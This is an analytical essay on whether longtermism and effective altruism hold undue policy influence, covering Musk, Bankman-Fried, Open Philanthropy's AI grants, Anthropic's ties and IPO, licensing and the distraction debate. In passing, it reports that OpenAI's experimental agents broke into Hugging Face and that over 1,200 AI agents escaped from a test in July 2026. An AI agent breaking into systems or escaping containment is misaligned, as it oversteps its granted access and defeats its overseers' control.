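Musk's power is longtermism's power only if longtermists have some ability to direct it, or if it at least serves their aims. They have tried to direct it. MacAskill had known Musk since they met at an effective altruism conference in 2015. *What We Owe the Past* recounts that in March 2022, after seeing Musk post about buying Twitter, MacAskill texted him to suggest that he talk to Sam Bankman-Fried, who was also interested in buying it. MacAskill later said that Bankman-Fried saw Twitter as a good investment that would leave him more to give away. Musk asked whether Bankman-Fried had "huge amounts of money", and bought the company without him. This exchange is better documented than MacAskill's view of Musk's endorsement, and it shows that a leading longtermist could reach Musk but achieved little by doing so.

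Musk's best-known act in government was leading the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. No longtermist programme called for this. Berger, who heads the largest longtermist-linked funder, told Smith that the agency had room for improvement but had done amazing work that was "catastrophically cut". Musk's time at DOGE is hard to see as evidence of longtermism's power, because it went so badly for causes that longtermists' closest allies had supported for years.

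Effective altruists have argued about whether to disown Musk. *The EA movement needs to be able to disown rogue supporters* said that the attack on USAID alone was reason enough. One commenter replied that there was nothing to disown beyond "a vague endorsement of a book" and some remarks on AI safety. Another pointed to the $10 million and to Musk's talk at the 2015 conference. Effective altruists had an obvious motive to play down the connection once Musk became unpopular, but a participant in an earlier forum discussion, *What do EAs think about the Twitter acquisition*, had already described him as only "somewhat EA-adjacent".

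Musk has since said more about rival AI companies than about effective altruism. One of them, Anthropic, has close ties to the movement. In February 2026 he accused its models of racial bias and called them "misanthropic and evil", according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk slams Anthropic AI models as 'misanthropic and evil'*. Five months later he said he had been wrong about Anthropic and called it the leader in AI, as eWeek's *Elon Musk Says He Was Wrong About Anthropic, Calls It AI Leader* (2026) reported. Neither statement shows whether he still finds MacAskill's philosophy a close match for his own.

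### Bankman-Fried

Bankman-Fried is a much better example of longtermist power than Musk, because he gave money as well as praise and let longtermists help decide how to spend it. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) traces the relationship to a lunch Bankman-Fried had with MacAskill in 2012. MacAskill was then promoting "earning to give", his name for taking a lucrative job in order to donate. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's company launched the FTX Future Fund, which MacAskill advised and which planned to give at least $100 million that year to projects meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects.

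The fund lasted nine months. When FTX collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff and advisers resigned and warned that it probably could not honour many of the grants it had promised. Effective Ventures, a charity MacAskill had helped to found, later agreed to return about $27 million to FTX's bankruptcy estate. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of seven counts of fraud and money laundering in November 2023. According to the New Statesman (2023), MacAskill said the fraud went against effective altruism's emphasis on integrity and acknowledged that he had not heeded warnings that people could misuse his ideas. The philosopher Eric Schliesser argued in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), published on Crooked Timber, that the movement had directly benefited from the fraud.

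FTX's collapse exposed how much longtermist organisations depended on one donor. Their influence is more fragile than their total funding suggests, because it can end within days if a donor goes bankrupt or changes their mind. This dependence also concentrates control, and once FTX's money was gone, Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune mattered even more to everyone still working in the field.

Bankman-Fried also tried to buy influence directly. In the May 2022 Democratic primary for Oregon's new Sixth Congressional District, a political committee he financed spent more than $10 million supporting Carrick Flynn. Flynn, a first-time candidate who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSET, campaigned on preventing pandemics. Rival candidates condemned the outside money during the race. Flynn lost to Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, who got about twice as many votes.

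One defeat doesn't show that campaign money never works, and it is even weaker evidence about fellowships and think tanks. Voters could see Flynn's advertisements and ask who had paid for them, whereas a policy adviser never has to win an election. It's also unclear how far a victory would have counted as longtermist influence. Pandemics kill people who are alive now, so a voter could have supported Flynn's main policy, pandemic prevention, without caring about the far future.

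### Is concern about AI risk longtermist?

The same is true of AI. Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* mentions "effective altruism" and "long-term risks" but never uses the word "longtermism". The risks were long-term in the sense that critics thought them distant or speculative compared with the bias and misinformation that AI already produces. In longtermism, "long-term" refers to when the people who matter will live. If an AI system kills everyone in 2035, nearly all the victims will be people alive today.

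Effective altruism is different again because it leaves open which causes to support, as MacAskill stressed to Mounk in *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*. Some critics build longtermism into the definition. Pirate Wires' *Misanthropic Altruism* (2026) describes effective altruists as believing that every sentient being "in every time" has an equal moral claim on every other. But equal concern for future people does not by itself make someone a longtermist. The argument for longtermism, as MacAskill set it out on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity he co-founded, also depends on our being able to improve future people's lives.

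Whether AI safety spending needs a longtermist justification depends partly on how likely AI is to cause extinction, as some rough arithmetic shows. MacAskill told Mounk that the best global health charities save a life for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 each, $1 billion saves 200,000 people. Spending it on AI safety would save as many of the roughly 8 billion people now alive, in expectation, if it cut the chance of extinction by one in 40,000. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone need only believe that the money would remove one part in 4,000 of that risk. But if the chance is one in a million, removing it completely would save only 8,000 people in expectation, so the grant would do less good than global health charities unless future generations count as well.

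When Coefficient Giving explained why it was rapidly increasing its AI grants in 2026, it cited experts who think that transformative AI may arrive within the next few years, and did not mention longtermism or future generations. MacAskill similarly said in 80,000 Hours' *Century in a decade* that he was concentrating on AI because of its "crazy" progress and because he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI arriving soon. Not mentioning longtermism proves little about motives, since longtermists have long known that a weaker claim is easier to persuade people of. But whether an argument about people alive today is right does not depend on its author's private beliefs about the far future.

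Critics can answer that people used longtermist reasoning to build the field and choose its priorities long before most people thought powerful AI was near. Berger's account supports them. He told Smith that his organisation took up AI safety about ten years earlier, when it seemed "a lot weirder", because AI might shape the whole future. He called this "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A low probability can also justify action for the sake of people alive today, if it is not too low, so the quotation alone does not show that the motive was longtermist. Open Philanthropy's own description of its early AI governance grants as motivated by longtermism is much stronger evidence.

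The critics are right about where much of the money and expertise came from. Longtermists paid to train specialists when few others would, and those specialists were available when governments became interested. The reasons the field's founders had may also have lasting effects, for instance by making extinction its central problem and leaving everyday harms to others. But a senator who listens to one of these specialists is not necessarily acting on longtermism, and may simply be afraid for constituents.

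Support for policies that only a longtermist has much reason to want would distinguish longtermism from concern for the present generation. MacAskill's recent work for Forethought, *Better Futures*, has an example. He puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80%, but expects that a surviving civilisation would achieve less than a tenth of the value it could. If the figures are exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk of extinction would raise it to 10%, while making the surviving civilisation twice as good would raise it to 16%. On these numbers, a longtermist might care more about which values shape civilisation over the next million years than about survival. The policies that Politico linked to Open Philanthropy's network in Washington, however, were licences for advanced AI and protection against engineered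 pathogens, which somebody who cared only about the present generation could also support.

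## Undue influence or ordinary advocacy

If someone who cares only about people alive today could support the policies that Open Philanthropy's grantees promoted, the case against the network rests mostly on the objection that its influence is wrong whatever it promotes. But environmental groups, churches and trade unions also pay people to try to change the law, so critics have to show that the longtermist funders are worse than ordinary advocates. They have argued that the funders stand to gain, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already causing, and that nobody can vote the donors out.

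### The ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

While Horizon's first fellows worked in Congress, Open Philanthropy had links to two of the companies that Congress was considering regulating. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* traced the links to OpenAI back to 2016, when Sam Altman led a $50 million investment in Asana, Moskovitz's software company. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the following year, and Asana and OpenAI shared a board member.

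The links to Anthropic were closer. Moskovitz was among the investors who put $124 million into the company in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, a senior officer for AI policy at Open Philanthropy, held one of Anthropic's four board seats. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once been roommates with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Jason Matheny of RAND had just joined the trust that helps govern the company. People have kept moving between Open Philanthropy and Anthropic since then. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving after almost seven years to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude models.

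Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, replied that the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work, not an investment, and that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz did have a stake in Anthropic, but he told Politico that any returns would be "entirely redirected back into our philanthropic work". In early 2025 he and Tuna moved the stake, by then very valuable, into a nonprofit, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Matrice Jacobine's *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (2026). Levine would not name the nonprofit, so outsiders cannot check where the proceeds go. Still, the transfer makes it hard to argue that the couple are shaping AI policy to get richer.

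A movement can have a financial interest even if its donors take nothing for themselves. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. That is 56 times what Coefficient Giving, which Smith called "a favorite of Anthropic executives", expected to give away in 2026. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization" and predicted that the listing would bring effective altruism billions.

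None of this money is certain. Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, reports that Anthropic's share filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. The figure in that title dates from less than a month before the listing, and the pledge gained more than $30 billion in value because the share price rose. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, observed that the size of Anthropic's giving depends on its share price. A nonprofit hoping for some of this money therefore has a reason to soften its criticism of the company, even if nobody at Anthropic asks it to.

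Connor Williams (2026) argued in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that the effective altruism movement had grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Trump administration officials say nearly the reverse, that effective altruists are holding the industry back. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells AI software to the US military, made a popular version of their case in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings* (2026). He wrote that effective altruists were trying to restrict Americans' access to the technology.

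The two charges contradict each other in their strongest forms, because a movement too compromised to restrain the industry is not much of an obstacle to it. They are compatible only if the movement restrains some companies for the benefit of others, most obviously Anthropic. That would be regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the firms they are meant to restrain.

There is some evidence that Anthropic wants rules that suit it, but less that the movement will help it get them. In October 2026 somebody leaked a bill the company had drafted. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long warned about AI risk, judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law. His *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) also called the company's safety culture inadequate. Moskovitz said in a statement about the listing that Anthropic and its rivals "should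 slow down and stop racing", which he would be unlikely to say if he wanted the shares to rise. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Williams could reply that complaining is easy, and that a movement serious about stopping Anthropic would refuse its founders' money. Most of that money has yet to arrive, so few organisations have had to decide whether to accept it.

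### Who gains from licensing

The argument about self-interest is most concrete when applied to licensing for advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that only some companies would be able to comply, so licensing would entrench the leading firms, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden those firms in particular and give an advantage to start-ups and independent researchers, whose less dangerous systems would not need a licence.

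Levine and Raji are partly talking about different competitors. Suppose, for illustration, that a licence costs $20 million. A company that spends $1 billion training a model pays 2% more. A challenger that spends $100 million on a model advanced enough to need a licence pays 20% more. A start-up with a model below the threshold pays nothing. Levine is right about the start-up, at least while it stays small, and Raji is right about the challenger. Which effect matters more depends on where the law sets the threshold and how much of the cost is fixed. Levine's reply did not address companies that want to grow past the threshold.

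One phrase in the RAND scientist Jeff Alstott's 2023 licensing plan supports Raji. The plan aimed to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced systems, partly by keeping the number of developers small. But someone who thinks such systems could kill millions of people will want few developers to have them, for the same reason that governments want few nuclear powers, so a policy can protect incumbents without that being its motive.

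AI companies disagreed about licensing. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". Clark's public opposition counts against the idea that licensing was a scheme to benefit Anthropic. Congress never passed the proposal, so nobody could observe who would have gained from it.

### Does extinction crowd out present harms?

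Raji also feared that the focus on existential danger would steer lawmakers away from the ways AI was already producing biased decisions, spreading misinformation, weakening privacy and threatening copyright. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He thought Congress would give AI one burst of attention and then move on, so whoever set the agenda in 2023 might set it for years. RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time.

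The best experiments on distraction test the public. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in Britain. They assigned people to read five news headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that the headlines would differ only in topic.

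Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The existential headlines made people more worried about catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings of AI's capability to cause it rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If these headlines distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who had read the existential headlines. The last column gives the probability of seeing an effect at least this large by chance, corrected for the many hypotheses tested.

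| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact if they happen | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they happen | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
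| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only one of the seven results suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about extinction thought that immediate harms would matter somewhat less, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one per category. In every group, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi have good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about bias or job losses, though they did not test the effect of years of such headlines.

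Their results are much weaker evidence about Congress. A survey participant can rate both dangers ten out of ten, but a Senate committee can hold only so many hearings, and its few technically trained staff can draft only so many bills. Legislators might therefore neglect present harms even if they and their voters worry about them as much as ever. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's work does not settle questions about agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention. The review also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

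*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers political focus and finds the distraction argument largely unsupported, because attention to immediate concerns has not declined and has sometimes grown alongside talk of extinction. This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim, but present harms might have received even more attention otherwise. Testing that would require comparing how Congress divided its hearings, bills and staff time before and after the fellows arrived. Congress did pass the Take It Down Act in 2025, which covers AI-generated intimate images published without consent, so it did not use Venkatasubramanian's "one shot" entirely on extinction.

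Crowding out is easier to see in budgets. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) cites the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety as a sign of how the idea of superintelligence shapes the allocation of resources. Moskovitz and Tuna would probably not have spent that money on algorithmic bias, but they might well have spent it on malaria. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) counts nearly $490 million of Coefficient Giving's roughly $840 million in 2025 grants as going to long-term and existential risk, against about $150 million for global health and development. The global poor therefore have more reason than American civil-rights groups to say that AI safety took money they would otherwise have received. But Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July 2026, as Pollard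 reported, so 2025 may have been an unusually bad year for global health.

Jacobin attributes the imbalance to AI safety letting the movement "spread money around a self-selecting community" of researchers and activists. But some of the money has paid for work that outsiders wanted. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Smith reported that OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse a breach in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

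### Who can say no to a foundation?

Even a disinterested donor whose grants crowd out nothing has far more say over public policy than other citizens. The political theorist Rob Reich set out this democratic objection in *Just Giving* (2018). A company that displeases its customers loses money, and a politician who displeases voters loses office, but a foundation doesn't have to answer to customers or voters. American taxpayers also subsidise foundations, which was part of Crary's complaint too.

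Reich nevertheless defends foundations in one role, testing risky ideas over decades. Companies avoid experiments that will not make a profit, and elected officials avoid those that will not produce results before the next election, but foundations can wait for results and risk failure. The public can then decide, through its government, whether to adopt the ideas that work.

Open Philanthropy's early grants for AI safety fit this defence well. In 2015 hardly any government was interested in the subject, and there was little profit in it. The US and UK governments have since set up their own AI safety institutes, which is what one would hope for on Reich's account. The fellowships are harder to defend this way, because Reich's argument depends on the public judging the experiment independently. Senators and their permanent aides still make the decisions, but the funder that pays for the research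 also helps pay the salaries of some of the staff who advise them on it, so it has some influence over that judgment.

In *Private Virtues, Public Vices* (2022), Emma Saunders-Hastings argues that even philanthropy with good results can damage equality between citizens. This happens when donors take control of matters that people should settle together, or substitute their own judgement for that of the people they mean to help. A donor could therefore be right about AI and still wrong her fellow citizens. The objection applies equally to the Carnegie and MacArthur money behind the 1991 law on Soviet weapons, which few people regret, so anyone who uses it against longtermists must also accept it against foundations they admire.

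Berger told Smith that philanthropy should back "non-majoritarian" causes, those with a strong ethical argument but no market and perhaps no chance of winning half the vote. He gave global health as an example, and farm animal welfare fits too. A longtermist can extend the argument to future people, who have neither votes nor money. But future people also cannot complain about what their self-appointed representatives do, whereas a charity that distributes bed nets can at least ask the people who use them.

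AI safety may no longer need Berger's defence. In a 2026 poll, 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. If the worry is that common, the funders are hardly imposing an eccentric fear on the country, and AI safety looks less like a cause that only philanthropy will support. But people can see a moderate risk without wanting licences or a pause, and Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought other harms more likely.

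Some ideas within the movement seem far from majority opinion. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) wrote that many effective altruists want humanity eventually to hand control of its future to an AI, and cited an estimate by the writer Ruxandra Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community agrees. Amodei had just denied holding this view. If the estimate is roughly right, the public has a better reason to ask who is advising its representatives than the licensing plan gave it, because most people worried about AI want to keep control of it. However, this is one writer's estimate of private opinions, and Politico's reporting did not link any Horizon fellow to the idea.

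### The Stanford Review's network

Critics who think longtermism's influence is hidden have often tried to expose it by tracing money and careers. Wang (2026) did this in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, written for the Stanford Review, a student publication. He alleged a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 21 July 2026. Two days later Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, and on 28 July about 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow automated AI development. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave the letter organisational support, and Wang traced both to effective altruism.

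Some of the links are real. Page Hedley of Guidelight spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and advises a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Other links are weaker than they look. Wang notes that Hedley was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund, but Hedley worked there in 2024 and 2025, well after the fund had closed. Wang also notes that Steven Adler of Guidelight gave money to a political committee funded mostly by a group that Anthropic finances. Donating to the committee does not show that Anthropic paid Adler or told him what to think.

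The larger problem is that shared funders would be expected with or without a plot. Foundations look for people who already agree with them, and people who worry about AI apply to foundations that share the worry. Their grantees will therefore often say the same thing at the same time, particularly in the week after more than 1,200 AI agents have escaped from a test. To support the charge of premeditation, Wang would need evidence that agreement alone would not produce, such as a campaign plan written before 21 July, a shared draft, or a grant that depended on signing. The open letter did take coordination, but its organisers named the two groups that helped.

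Wang also points out that Lieu and Jay Obernolte, who introduced another AI bill on the same day, had both received donations from Anthropic. It is fair to tell voters this. But American companies commonly donate to legislators who oversee their industry, and donors tend to choose politicians who already lean toward their views.

### Grants, lobbying and campaign money

Whether this influence is unusually large depends on the comparison. Five big technology companies spent $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, 23 times what Open Philanthropy had set aside for the first Horizon fellows, but that lobbying covered all of the companies' policy interests, not just AI. The four grants to RAND and CSET came to $112.5 million, more than the companies' lobbying for that year, although the think tanks received the money over about five years and spent much of it on research of a kind lobbyists don't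 do. Coefficient Giving's total for AI safety, expected to exceed $1 billion in 2026, is larger than any of these figures but the least comparable to lobbying, because so much of it pays for laboratories and training. If research counts, the industry's research has to count too, and Anthropic alone raised more than $80 billion when it listed its shares.

Committees that favoured AI safety or opposed the industry spent $44.4 million in the 2026 midterms, about 1.6 times the $27.9 million spent by the industry's own committees. Moskovitz is also one of the country's biggest Democratic donors, and those donations are separate from Coefficient Giving's grants. The committee totals make it hard to describe the safety movement as a few outspent idealists. But the spending was not simply a contest between longtermists and the industry, because much of the safety side's money came from Anthropic,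 an AI company that will itself be subject to any rules its candidates write.
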